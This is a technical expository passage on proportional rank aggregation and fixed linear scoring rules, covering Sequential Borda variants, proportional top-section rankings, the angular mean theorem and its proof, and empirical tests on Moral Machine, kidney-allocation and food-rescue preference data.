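sPJR addresses this by adding up the shares of people with different rankings. Sequential Borda can fail it, because a group can overpay even when none of its types does. Suppose the population has these four types:

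| Share | Ranking | Starting budget |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | B, C, A, D, E | 3.5 |
| 35% | C, B, A, D, E | 3.5 |
| 15% | A, D, E, B, C | 1.5 |
| 15% | A, D, E, C, B | 1.5 |

A, B and C tie for first place with 26 points each, and we can break the tie in favour of A. The price is four units. Under Sequential Borda, each of the two larger types pays about 1.08 units. Neither overpays on its own, since each wants A above both D and E and could pay up to two units. But together they pay about 2.15 units for the same two pairs.

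The *Flow-adjusting Borda rule* prevents this. It chooses the winner of each place as before, but it deducts one unit for each pair instead of for each place, and only from types that want the pair in that order. The two larger types can therefore contribute at most two units to A, one for "A above D" and one for "A above E". The smaller types contribute the other two units, for "A above B" and "A above C". Each of the four types contributes one unit.

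The larger types now keep a little more money, which is enough to change the result. Sequential Borda ranks the items A, B, D, C, E, and the new rule ranks them A, B, C, D, E. The number of pairs ranked the way at least one of the larger types wants rises from seven to eight. They were entitled to seven, so sPJR did not require the change.

Lederer needed a much bigger example, with 26 items and 325 pairs, to show that Sequential Borda can break sPJR. Four rankings with a combined share of about 90% are entitled to 293 pairs but get only 292. The shortfall begins when first place is filled, which uses about 22.1 of the four rankings' units but gives them only 21 pairs. The paper does not estimate how common or how large such failures are.

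The new rule calculates the payments using maximum flow, a standard method for sending as much as possible through a network with limited capacities. Money flows from the types to the pairs they want, and each pair can take at most one unit. Many payment schemes may achieve the maximum, so the rule picks one whose payments are as close as possible to those of Sequential Borda.

The proof of sPJR is nearly the same as the proof of uPJR. A group entitled to ℓ pairs has at least ℓ units, but it can spend them only on pairs that some member wants. If there were only ℓ − 1 such pairs in the final ranking, the group would have at least one unit left. This cannot happen, because the new rule also leaves at most 0.75 units unspent.

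However, sPJR can hold for a group whose individual members get very little. It counts a pair if even one member wants it, so it is automatically satisfied for any group that contains two people with opposite rankings. This is the same weakness that PJR has in committee elections. For this reason, Lederer also looks at the average number of pairs on which a group's members agree with the final ranking. Under both Borda rules, any group with a share s averages at least

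(s/4) × m(m−1)/2 − 3/16

pairs. The worst case in the proof is a group whose money all goes towards the last few places, when each win settles few pairs.

For a group of 30% and a batch of ten items, the bound is about 3.2 of the 45 pairs, well below the 13.5 that would match the group's share. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the bound covers every group, including those whose members have nothing in common. If half the population wants one ranking and half wants its reverse, average agreement is half the pairs, whatever ranking the community chooses. The bound for the whole population is about a quarter of the pairs.

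Lederer describes this bound as stronger than a similar one for Squared Kemeny, which guarantees nothing to groups of 25% or less. This is true for small groups, but for long rankings, the Squared Kemeny bound is higher for groups above about 29% and comes close to one half, the best possible guarantee, for the whole population. A community that cares mainly about large, loose groups could still have reason to prefer Squared Kemeny, even though it can leave a small type with nothing.

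### How far down must a group read?

All these rules give a pair at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a pair at the top, but someone who reads only the first page of search results may care much more about that page. Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Rankings*, therefore ask for every top section of a ranking to be proportional, whether it contains three items or thirty. In one of their examples, 50% of people searching for "Armstrong" mean Neil, 30% mean Lance and 20% mean Louis. Sorting by popularity would fill the first page with results about Neil.

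In this approach, people approve items instead of ranking them. Any committee rule that fills seats one at a time then ranks the items by the order in which it elects them. Sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén both work this way. When 70 voters approved list A and 30 approved list B, both rules elected items in the order A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A, so the top of the ranking is roughly proportional wherever it is cut off. Full PAV cannot produce a ranking this way because an item can lose its seat when the committee grows.

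Giving each group its share of the top positions is a different goal from giving each group its share of agreement on pairs of items. Suppose 70% of people rank ten items from 1 to 10 and 30% want the reverse order. The minority is entitled to have the shared ranking agree with it on 13 of the 45 pairs.

- Alternating between the two types' favourites in the order above can give 1, 2, 10, 3, 4, 9, 5, 6, 8, 7. The minority sees its favourite in third place but agrees with only 12 pairs, one too few.
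- The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 6 gives the majority 31 pairs and the minority 14, which satisfies both entitlements. But the top four places all go to the majority's favourites.

The goals are sometimes compatible. According to Lederer, the rules in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions in every top section of the ranking and come close to satisfying uPJR.

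Skowron and colleagues define how many approved items a group can reasonably expect in the top section of a ranking. If 25% of voters all approve the same three items, they can expect one of those items in the top four, two in the top eight and all three in the top 12. They can't expect more than three, because they agree on only three. If we measure a group by the average number of approved items its members get, it can be impossible to meet every group's expectation. Suppose three voters approve one item each (a, b and c), and three others approve one pair each (a and b, b and c, and a and c). Each item has three supporters, who are half the electorate and can expect one approved item in the top two. But whichever item comes third, one of its supporters has no approved item in the top two and the other two have one each, so they average two-thirds.

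They therefore ask a more flexible question, which is how far down the ranking a group must read before its members have found a given number of approved items on average. If a group has a share α and its members all approve at least λ items, the ideal answer is λ/α places. For a quarter of the voters and three items, this is 12. The proven guarantees for the same group are much weaker:

| Rule | General formula | Places to read for α = 25%, λ = 3 |
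|---|---|---|
| Ranking by number of approvals | None for groups below half | No limit |
| Sequential PAV | 2(λ+1)²/α² | 512 |
| Sequential Phragmén, 2016 bound | 5λ/α² + 1/α | 244 |
| Sequential Phragmén, 2021 bound | (2λ+2)/α | 32 |

*Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (Israel and Brill, 2021) lowered the bound from 244 to 32 with a better proof for the same rule. These figures are upper limits for the worst case, so they don't show that sequential PAV actually makes groups read further than sequential Phragmén does.

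Israel and Brill study rankings whose users do not always take the top item. Their main example is a live question session where the audience votes for questions and a moderator picks from the list. Even if the list starts out proportional, the moderator may choose a question from further down, which disrupts that proportionality.

They propose two ways to update the list after each choice. A *dynamic* rule keeps the remaining list balanced, given past choices. A *myopic* rule sorts the questions by how suitable each would be as the next choice. Suppose five people vote for a and b, three vote for c and d, and one votes for e. The dynamic versions of sequential PAV and Phragmén start with a, c, b, d, e. If the moderator picks b, the list becomes c, a, d, e. The myopic versions start with a, b, c, d, e and then switch to c, d, a, e, which moves both of the three-person group's questions to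 the top.

In simulations with 60 voters and 20 candidates, sorting by votes gave a group very little until it became the largest. Under all four proportional rules, a group's satisfaction with the chosen questions rose in line with its size. The dynamic rules also kept a group of 25% of voters steadily represented in the top five, while under the myopic rules its representation fluctuated from one choice to the next.

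Compensating one group can still hurt someone who has received nothing. In another of their examples, one person votes for question a, three vote for b, and three vote for both a and c. All the rules initially rank a first. If the moderator picks c, the proportional rules move b above a, because three of the four people who voted for a have already had a question answered. This hurts the fourth person, who has had none answered.

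### Keeping a few rankings instead of one

A community that finds one ranking too restrictive could keep several and rotate between them or combine them by voting. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to represent many rankings with a few. They are motivated by the training of language models on human feedback, where developers fit a reward function to people's judgements and use it to score answers. Fitting a separate function for each of millions of people would cost too much, but a few functions could act as a jury.

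Even several rankings together cannot always divide every pair in proportion. Under a proportional division, if half of all people want A above B, then half of the chosen rankings put A above B, and the same holds for every other pair, with fractions rounded down. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any number of chosen rankings from two up to two fewer than the number of people, there are preferences for which no selection achieves this. This requirement is stricter than uPJR, which fixes how many pairs a type gets but not which ones.

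We can always choose a set of rankings that is proportional about top positions. For example, if half of all people put an item in their top three, we can ensure that at least half of the chosen rankings do too, again rounding down, and we can do this for every item and every cut-off at once. There is a similar guarantee for solid coalitions. We can also divide every pair in proportion when preferences are *single-crossing*, which means that people can be lined up so that the preferred order of any two items changes at most once along the line. In that case, the chosen rankings can come from the people themselves.

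## Can one fixed scoring rule give each group its share over time?

One fixed scoring vector can give every type at least its population share of agreement if the items are spread evenly in all directions. Baharav and colleagues prove this for the *angular mean*, the vector that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to all types' vectors. Averaging everyone's weights is a more obvious choice, but it can leave a minority with no agreement.

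The Sequential Borda rule already guarantees each type its share of a single batch, but it has to rank every batch from scratch. The order of pantries A and B can depend on which other pantries are in the batch, because each placement uses up some of the types' limited budgets. Under a fixed linear rule, the order of A and B depends only on their own features. A pantry can calculate its score, and two pantries with the same features always get the same score.

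Applying a fixed vector also takes little computation. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used the judgements of 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas. They fitted a scoring vector to each person's answers and then averaged the vectors, because computing each person's predicted preferences and tallying them would have taken extremely long, too long for a car about to crash.

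Baharav and colleagues assume, as a best case, that the community knows everyone's scoring vector exactly. If no single vector could be fair to every type even then, methods that start with less information, such as fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers, would be unlikely to succeed.

### From angles to agreement

Suppose items arrive in batches of m, each item drawn independently from the same distribution. A rule satisfies *long-run proportionality* if every type with population share α agrees with the rule on at least α × m(m−1)/2 pairs per batch, on average. No rule can guarantee every type more than its share. If two opposed types each make up 50% of the population, they divide the pairs between them, so at least one gets half or less.

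To check whether a scoring vector meets this condition, we need to know how often two vectors agree. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) derive this frequency from the angle between the two vectors.

Take two items with two features each, and draw an arrow from item y to item x. A scoring vector θ ranks x higher if the arrow points to θ's side of the line at right angles to θ. A second vector ψ has its own dividing line. The two lines cross and cut the plane into four wedges. In one opposite pair of wedges, θ and ψ give the same order, and in the other pair they disagree. Each wedge of disagreement is exactly as wide as the angle between θ and ψ. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, it lands in one of those two wedges with probability 2 × angle/360°. The agreement rate is therefore

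1 − angle/180°.

The formula also holds for more than two features, because only the part of the arrow in the plane of θ and ψ affects the two comparisons, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction. Baharav and colleagues extend the formula from one pair to a batch of any size. The pairs in a batch are not independent, since they share items, but the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

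The weights (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) from the food example are about 37° apart, so they should agree on 79.5% of pairs over time. They agreed on only one of the three pairs in the original batch, because agreement in a small batch can be far from the average. The two people in the food study whose vectors are furthest apart, at about 110°, should still agree on 39% of pairs.

### When are all directions equally likely?

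The arrow between two items is equally likely to point in any direction if the items have a *spherically symmetric* distribution, meaning that an item's likelihood depends only on its distance from the centre. Baharav and colleagues consider this natural in many settings, such as when the features are independent and measured as population percentiles.

That example is not quite right, because two independent percentiles spread the items evenly over a square, and a square's corners break the symmetry. Independent features have a spherically symmetric distribution only if they all follow normal distributions with the same variance. Still, the formula is off by less than half a percentage point for items spread evenly over a square.

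Correlated features cause more trouble. The food study used both the median income and the poverty rate of the people each recipient serves. These presumably move in opposite directions, so the items bunch along a diagonal and some arrows are much more common than others. If the items form an ellipse, as correlated normal features do, the community can stretch and rotate the features until the ellipse becomes a circle. It must then convert everyone's weights to the new features before measuring angles.

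Even a change of units alters the angles. Suppose we divide travel times by 30 instead of 60, which doubles all the travel scores. The same two people now need the weights (−0.5, 2) and (−1, 1) to produce the same rankings as before, and the angle between their vectors falls from 37° to 31°.

### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging is a sensible way to divide a budget. If 70% of people want to spend everything on one project and 30% want to spend it on another, the average proposal splits the money 70 to 30. A ranking rule, however, depends only on the direction of the average, which for the two opposed types is the majority's direction. Baharav and colleagues note that this failure does not depend on the batch size or the distribution of items.

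Feffer and colleagues studied cases where the two types are not fully opposed. They gave every vector the same length and calculated the share of disputed pairs that the minority wins. This share was always below the minority's share of the population, and the shortfall grew with the angle between the types. The table applies their model to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the types | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputed pairs the minority wins | All pairs the minority agrees with |
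|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 17° | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 23° | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 25° | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 19° | 13% | 27% |
| 170° | 7° | 4% | 10% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns support different conclusions. At 120°, the minority wins only 21% of the disputes, but it agrees with the rule on 47% of all pairs because the two types want the same order for many of them. Long-run proportionality counts all pairs, so by that standard averaging is acceptable at 120° but fails at 150°.

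Once the angle between the majority and the minority exceeds about 120°, the average moves back towards the majority as the minority's views become more distant. This happens because the average minimises the weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to the types' vectors. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(angle), and its rate of change is proportional to the sine of the angle. A type therefore pulls hardest when it is at 90° to the rule and hardly at all near 180°, where a further increase in the angle adds almost nothing to the squared distance.

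Replacing the mean with a median still doesn't give the minority its share. Feffer and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median weight for each feature separately. With two types, each median is the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute at any angle. They also discuss random dictatorship, which adopts the weights of one randomly drawn member. If the community draws only once and keeps the rule, a 30% minority has a 30% chance of winning every later dispute and a 70% chance of winning none.

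### Why the earlier proofs do not apply

The exchange proof for proportional approval voting (PAV) relies on replacing a single winner with one that a neglected group supports. A fixed linear rule doesn't allow such an isolated swap. To reverse the order of one pair, the community must turn the scoring vector, and turning it by one degree reverses about one pair in 180 across all present and future batches. Some of those reversals help the neglected group, but others may hurt it.

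Sequential Phragmén also depends on such swaps, and Masařík and colleagues prove that it too loses its guarantee whenever the constraints do not form a matroid. In their counterexample for PAV, electing one candidate blocks two others. A large group deserves that candidate, but PAV elects the other two because they add more to the score. Researchers have only recently begun to study proportionality under such general constraints, according to *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026).

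The proof for the sum of logarithms requires the set of available agreement rates to be convex. Mixing several rules over time makes it convex, but with a single vector it may not be. Suppose type P makes up 30% of the population and its vector points to 0°. Types Q and R make up 35% each, and their vectors are 131° from P's, one on each side.

If the community alternated between Q's vector and R's, P would agree with the ranking of 27% of pairs, and Q and R with 73% each. No single vector produces these rates. With two features, only two directions give Q and R equal agreement. A vector in the same direction as P's gives P, Q and R 100%, 27% and 27%, and one in the opposite direction gives them 0%, 73% and 73%.

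In this example, maximising the sum of logarithms over single vectors does not give every group its share. The sum is highest at Q's vector and, by symmetry, at R's. Either choice gives P only 27% of the pairs, less than its 30% share. A fixed rule therefore needs a different objective and a different proof.

### Averaging directions

The angular mean replaces straight-line distances with angles. It is the vector θ that minimises

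α₁ × angle(θ, θ₁)² + … + α_n × angle(θ, θ_n)²,

where θᵢ is the vector of type i and αᵢ is its population share. Each type's pull is now proportional to its share times its angle, so it keeps growing all the way to 180°.

In the 70/30 example, a vector at angle x from the majority is 180° − x from the minority if it lies on a shortest route between them. The total is 0.7x² + 0.3(180 − x)², which is lowest when 0.7x = 0.3(180 − x), at x = 54°. The majority's agreement rate is then 1 − 54/180 = 70%, and the minority's is 1 − 126/180 = 30%.

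The same calculation works for two types at any angle. The angular mean divides the angle between their vectors so that each type wins exactly its population share of the disputes. At 150°, a 30% minority agrees with the rule on 42% of all pairs, compared with 27% under averaging. In the three-type example, the angular mean is 126° from P's vector, on either Q's side or R's. If it is on Q's side, P agrees with the rule on 30% of pairs, Q on 97% and R on 43%.

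Two exactly opposed types have more than one angular mean, since 54° from the majority can be in either direction. Suppose the majority's weights on travel time and poverty are (−1, 2), and the minority's are (1, −2). The two solutions are approximately these:

- (−0.99, 0.16) sides with the majority on both features, but it puts far more weight on short drives than on poverty.
- (0.46, 0.89) favours poor neighbourhoods, as the majority wants, and long drives, as the minority wants.

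Both solutions give 70% and 30% agreement if the items are spherically symmetric, but they rank the three pantries in opposite orders (A, B, C and C, B, A), so they send food to very different places. Baharav and colleagues assume that some fixed procedure breaks such ties. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either solution, so a community would have to choose on other grounds.

Near a tie, small changes in people's views can shift the angular mean a lot. If the minority's vector is 179° from the majority's in one direction, the angular mean is about 54° from the majority's in that direction. If the minority's vector then moves two degrees, past the point opposite the majority's, the angular mean jumps about 107° to the other side. Both types' agreement rates stay the same, but many individual decisions change.

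### Why no type is too far away

Suppose a type with population share α is at an angle L from the angular mean θ*. By the theorem, L is at most (1 − α) × 180°. The angle formula then implies that the type agrees with θ* on at least a fraction 1 − (1 − α) = α of the pairs. For example, a type with 30% of the population is at most 126° from θ* and agrees with it on at least 30% of the pairs.

Baharav and colleagues' theorem covers any number of features. To prove it, they assume that L is above the limit and then find a vector with a lower total than θ*, which is impossible because θ* has the lowest total. They credit the version for two features, where all the vectors lie on a circle, to Hotz and Huckemann's *Intrinsic Means on the Circle* (2011).

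1. **Find a competing vector.** On the sphere of all vectors of length one, draw the great circle (a full-sized circle, like the equator) through θ* and the type's vector. Start at θ* and move away from the type by s = 360° × α. This route passes the point opposite the type and approaches the type from the other side. The squared angle to the type is now (360 − L − s)², in degrees.
2. **Limit the cost to other types.** The move may take the vector further from another type j, which was at an angle l_j from θ*. Toponogov's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that if a triangle on a sphere and a flat triangle have two equal sides with the same angle between them, the third side is no longer on the sphere than on the flat surface. The law of cosines for flat triangles then gives an upper limit for the new squared angle, l_j² + s² + 2 × l_j × s × cos γ_j. Here γ_j is the angle at θ* between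 the directions to type j and to the original type.
3. **Use the balance at the minimum.** Since θ* has the lowest total, a tiny move along the great circle cannot lower it in either direction. The types' pulls along the circle must therefore cancel. In symbols, α × L plus the sum of α_j × l_j × cos γ_j over all the other types equals zero.
4. **Add up the changes.** Multiply each type's change in squared angle by its share and add the results. The balance condition removes all the cosines, and the total change is at most s² + 720α(180 − s − L). With s = 360α, this equals 720α × ((1 − α) × 180 − L).

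If L is greater than (1 − α) × 180°, the last expression is negative. The competing vector then has a lower total than θ*, which is the contradiction.

Step 3 requires the total to change smoothly at θ*. The squared angle to a type has a sharp peak at the point directly opposite it, so the argument would fail if θ* were there. But θ* minimizes the total, and a minimum can never be at such a point, because moving away in at least one direction would lower the total. Hotz and Huckemann had shown this for the circle, and Baharav and colleagues prove it for every great circle on a sphere.

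If α is above one half, the move in step 1 is longer than 180°, and the triangle in step 2 doesn't work as described. The proof then uses a triangle with a corner at the point opposite θ*, which leads to the same limit. The published proof also has a small error, because it applies Toponogov's theorem with a sphere as the comparison surface but then uses the law of cosines for flat triangles. The theorem covers the flat comparison too, so the result still holds.

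The 70/30 example shows why the route has this length. The minority is exactly at its limit of 126°, and the route is 0.3 × 360 = 108° long. It starts 54° from the majority on one side and ends 54° from the majority on the other, at the second angular mean, where the total is the same. If the minority's angle at the start were any larger, the far end would be better, so the start would not be a minimum.

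### Finding the angular mean

No known formula gives the angular mean directly for any number of features. A computer can search for it by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly turns the vector a little in the direction that lowers the total fastest. But the total can have several low points, so the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

Afsari, Tron and Vidal (2012), in *The Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finding the Riemannian Center of Mass*, prove that this kind of search is certain to succeed on a sphere under certain conditions on how widely the points are spread, how long each step is, and where the search starts. No such guarantee can cover exactly opposed types, because there is no unique minimum.

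Baharav and colleagues suggest starting the search from the ordinary average, which often works well in practice. In the 70/30 example, though, the ordinary average is the majority's vector, directly opposite the minority's, so the search starts on a sharp peak in the minority's squared angle, where the direction of steepest descent is undefined. A small random nudge would move the search off this peak. For a more complicated population, it would be safer to start from many vectors and keep the best result.

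With only two features, there is an exact way to find the angular mean. Hotz and Huckemann prove that for n people who count equally, every possible angular mean is one of n evenly spaced points on the circle. One of those points is the plain average of everyone's angles. If seven people are at 0° and three are at 180°, the average is 54°, and the other nine candidates follow at intervals of 36°. Of these ten, 54° and 306° tie for the lowest total, matching the two solutions found above. Hotz and Huckemann also show that such ties have zero probability if people's angles come from a continuous distribution.

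An approximate angular mean works nearly as well as the exact one. Baharav and colleagues prove that if the chosen vector is within a small angle of the angular mean, each type's agreement rate falls by at most that angle divided by 180°. An error of 1.8° therefore lowers each type's agreement rate by at most one percentage point.

### The same rule from counting disagreements

The angular mean uses squared angles, much as the Squared Kemeny rule uses squared disagreements. Unlike that rule, it never leaves a small type with nothing, at least for spherically symmetric items.

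Baharav and colleagues also consider a community that chooses one scoring vector to minimise the expected Squared Kemeny cost over future batches. This vector approaches the angular mean as batches grow, but it can follow the majority completely when batches contain only two items.

The reason lies in what the square contains. Let p be the probability that a type disagrees with the rule on a random pair, which equals their angle divided by 180°. Squaring the number of disagreements in a batch means multiplying every pair's result (1 for a disagreement, 0 for an agreement) by every other pair's result and by its own. The products are of three kinds:

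- A pair multiplied by itself contributes p on average.
- Two pairs with no item in common are independent, so their product contributes p².
- Two pairs that share one item contribute something between p² and p.

| Items in the batch | Products of a pair with itself | Products of pairs sharing one item | Products of pairs sharing no item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 720 | 1,260 |
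| 100 | 4,950 | 970,200 | 23,527,350 |

In a batch of 100, about 96% of the products contribute p², so minimising the expected cost is almost the same as minimising the weighted sum of squared angles. In a batch of ten, only 62% of the products do.

A batch of two has one product, which contributes p. The rule therefore minimises the weighted sum of unsquared angles. For the two opposed types, this sum is 0.7x + 0.3(180 − x) = 54 + 0.4x, which is lowest at x = 0, the majority's vector. A community that compares only two items at a time, such as two answers from a language model, would have to minimise the squared angles directly to protect the minority.

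## What does each group get within a batch, and in tests on real data?

If the items are spread evenly in all directions, the angular mean gives each type its population share of agreement on average over many batches. But a rule can achieve this average and still give a type nothing in some batches. For example, if two opposed types with 70% and 30% of the population take turns setting the ranking, in proportion to their size, both get exactly their share in the long run, yet in each batch one of them disagrees with the entire ranking.

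Baharav and colleagues therefore also study a stricter measure. A type's *level* in a batch is its agreement rate divided by its population share. A type with 30% of the population that agrees with 15% of the pairs has a level of 0.5, and a level of 1 means that it gets exactly its share. There are two ways to summarise these levels:

- The *long-run level* averages each type's level over many batches and then takes the lowest average.
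- The *per-batch level* takes the lowest level in each batch and then averages over batches.

A rule satisfies *per-batch proportionality* if its per-batch level is at least 1. Taking turns has a long-run level of 1 for the two opposed types but a per-batch level of 0.

The per-batch level cannot exceed the long-run level. In each batch, the lowest level is at most the level of any given type. This remains true when we average over batches, so the per-batch level is at most every type's average, including the lowest average, which is the long-run level.

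An even stricter standard would require a level of 1 in every batch, but no rule can meet it. A batch of two items has only one pair, so if two types order that pair differently, the ranking must disagree with one of them.

### Three items in a line

Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule can satisfy per-batch proportionality for every population, even when all entitlements are whole numbers of pairs. The proof works for any batch of three or more items. With three items, it uses two opposed types. One makes up a third of the population and is entitled to one pair, and the other makes up two thirds and is entitled to two pairs.

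Each pair goes to exactly one type, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each outcome occurs under the angular mean, which is 60° from the larger type's vector, if the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

| Pairs for the smaller type | Its level | Larger type's level | Lower of the two | Chance under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
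| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The lower level is never above 1, so a rule can average 1 only if it practically always gives the smaller type exactly one pair. No fixed vector does this. If the community adopts the larger type's vector, the smaller type gets nothing in any batch. If it adopts any other vector, that vector and the smaller type's vector both give higher scores to items further along the direction halfway between them. When the three items lie on a line in this direction, the rule ranks them exactly as the smaller type wants, and the larger type gets nothing.

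The order stays the same if each of the three items is close enough to its place on the line, compared with the gaps between them. Three random items almost never lie exactly on a line, but if they can fall anywhere within some region, batches this close to one have a positive probability. The lower level is 0 in these batches and at most 1 in all others, so its average is below 1.

The proof doesn't give the size of the shortfall. For the angular mean, the average from the table is 0.41 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.51, compared with a long-run level of exactly 1 in the same example.

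This result does not apply to the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, because the rule ranks each batch afresh. Suppose the larger type wants the ranking A, B, C and has a budget of two units, while the smaller type wants C, B, A and has one unit. A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 2, so A comes first. The smaller type ranks A last, so the full charge of two units comes out of the larger type's budget. Only the smaller type has any budget left, so C comes second. The ranking A, C, B agrees with the larger type on two pairs and with the smaller type on one.

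If B lies between A and C on a line, no linear rule can produce this ranking, because B's score is always between the other two. Sequential Borda uses only the types' rankings, so the items' positions don't affect its output. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* proves that Sequential Borda gives each type its entitlement, rounded down, in every batch, so its per-batch level is at least 1 when all entitlements are whole numbers. Otherwise, the rounding can give a type less than its entitlement.

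### How large must a batch be?

Batches in which all the items are nearly in a line become rare as batches grow. Baharav and colleagues prove that for any fixed scoring vector,

per-batch level ≥ long-run level − E/α, where E = √(ln n / (2⌊m/2⌋)).

Here n is the number of types, α is the share of the smallest type, m is the number of items, and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. For even m, E is √(ln n / m). The result does not require spherically symmetric items.

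This is because a type's agreement rate in a large batch is usually close to its long-run average. The proof has to account for pairs sharing items. In a batch of ten, a single odd item affects nine of the 45 pairs. If we shuffle the ten items and pair them off, we get five pairs with no item in common, which are independent. The agreement rate for the whole batch is the average of these five-pair rates over all possible shuffles, so it varies no more than a single five-pair rate does. The ln n term appears because, with more types, at least one is more likely to have a bad batch.

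A second version of the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of types. Types with similar vectors tend to have bad batches together, so even infinitely many types cannot all vary independently. But with the published constants, the version with ln n is stronger for any number of types up to the world's population.

The bound is weakest for small types because E, an error in the agreement rate, is divided by α to give the error in the level. If the long-run level is 1, the bound is uninformative until E falls below α, which takes more than about ln n/α² items.

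| Population | Items needed for a bound above zero | Items needed to guarantee half of each share |
|---|---|---|
| Two types, 70% and 30% | 8 | 32 |
| Ten types of 10% | 232 | 922 |
| Two types, 99% and 1% | 6,932 | 27,726 |
| 100 types of 1% | 46,052 | 184,208 |

A related bound covers a single type. The chance that its agreement rate in a batch of size m falls at least δ below its long-run average is at most e to the power −2⌊m/2⌋δ². For a type that averages 30%, the chance of getting 15% or less is at most 11% in a batch of 100. In a batch of ten, the bound is 80%, so it guarantees little. These are worst-case limits, and actual batches may do much better.

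### Whose preferences did the tests use?

Baharav and colleagues tested five rules with the preferences of three sets of voters.

| Data | Voters | Features | Average angle between two voters | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 countries | 24 | 21° | 54° |
| Kidney allocation | 404 people | 8 | 57° | 147° |
| 412 Food Rescue | 19 people | 7 | 62° | 110° |

All three studies had asked people to choose between two alternatives at a time, and the researchers fitted a scoring vector to each voter's choices. For the Moral Machine, each voter is a whole country, as in the test by Chandak and colleagues. Baharav and colleagues pooled the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses 137 countries as voters, and it excludes any country whose model fits fewer than half of the answers used to train it.

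The kidney data come from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life years gained, time on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions. When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when it involved harder trade-offs. A vector fitted to these answers is therefore only an estimate, and what it estimates may itself be changing.

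Three of the five rules each use one fixed vector: the ordinary average, the angular mean and the *geometric median*, which minimises the sum of unsquared straight-line distances. The other two, Borda and Sequential Borda, rank each batch separately.

The preferences were real, but the items were computer-generated in 2,000 batches of ten and spread evenly over a sphere, so the main tests satisfied the condition of the angular mean theorem by design.

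Each voter was treated as a separate type with an equal share of 1/n. Of the 45 pairs in a batch, a participant in the food study was entitled to agreement on 2.4, a country to 0.33 and a participant in the kidney study to 0.11. The last two figures round down to zero, so Sequential Borda guaranteed voters no agreement in two of the three datasets, though it could still give them some.

These tiny shares also make the reported levels hard to interpret. Dividing a level by the number of voters turns it back into an agreement rate.

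### When voters mostly agree

On the original data, all five rules gave nearly the same results. This table shows the angular mean's.

| Data | Long-run level | Worst-off voter's long-run agreement | Per-batch level | Worst-off voter's agreement, batch by batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 111 | 81% | 98 | 72% |
| Kidney allocation | 135 | 33% | 112 | 28% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 11 | 58% | 9.8 | 52% |

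The kidney levels describe the unhappiest voter, even though they look the most impressive. With 404 voters, the ordinary average has a level of 134, so its unhappiest voter agrees with the rule on about 33% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% for a random order.

The kidney results also show that the convergence theorem's bound is loose. With 404 voters and ten items, E is 77 percentage points, which is too large for the theorem to be useful for these batches. The actual gap between the two measures was about six points.

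The fixed rules did equally well because they chose almost the same vector. The average and the angular mean were at most 1.2° apart in all three datasets. Baharav and colleagues prove that they must be close when voters are similar. If every vector is within an angle R of some common direction, and R is below 90°, the two means differ by at most

arctan((2R − sin 2R)/cos R),

with R in radians inside the brackets. This is about 3.4° when R is 20°, but 39° when R is 45°.

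Pooling people by country probably explains part of the similarity in the Moral Machine data, since it averages out disagreements within each country. Chandak and colleagues had worked around this similarity by selecting divisive alternatives, while Baharav and colleagues instead made the voters more divided.

### Two features at a time

For each dataset, the tests used only the two features that made the angles between voters vary most. In the Moral Machine data, these were the numbers of large women and male executives among the people at risk. In the kidney data, they were drinking and past crimes, and in the food data, they were the time since an organisation's last donation and its total donations so far. The average angle between two voters rose to between 78° and 86°, close to the 90° we would expect from random directions.

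The table shows the worst-off voter's long-run agreement rate, with the reported level in brackets.

| Rule | Moral Machine | Kidney allocation | 412 Food Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share to which each voter is entitled* | 0.7% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 5% (1) |
| Ordinary average | 0.3% (0.4) | 0.07% (0.3) | 10% (1.9) |
| Geometric median | 0.7% (0.9) | 1.1% (4.5) | 4% (0.7) |
| Angular mean | 1.4% (1.9) | 0.8% (3.3) | 15% (2.8) |
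| Borda | 3% (4.5) | 3% (11) | 9% (1.7) |
| Sequential Borda | 22% (30) | 19% (76) | 30% (5.7) |

The angular mean is the only fixed rule that gives every voter their share in all three datasets. The average also gives every voter their share in the food data, as does the median in the kidney data, where it even beats the angular mean. Baharav and colleagues' claim that the average and the median both fall substantially short is therefore too sweeping.

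Still, under the angular mean, someone in the kidney data agrees with the rule on less than 1% of the pairs, because their vector is about 178.5° from the rule's. When voters' vectors point almost everywhere around a circle, any fixed vector has someone nearly opposite it. If n voters are evenly spaced around the circle, then whatever vector the community chooses, some voter is within 180°/n of the point opposite it and so agrees with the rule on at most 1/n of the pairs. Each voter's share is also 1/n, so no fixed rule could give all of these voters more than their share.

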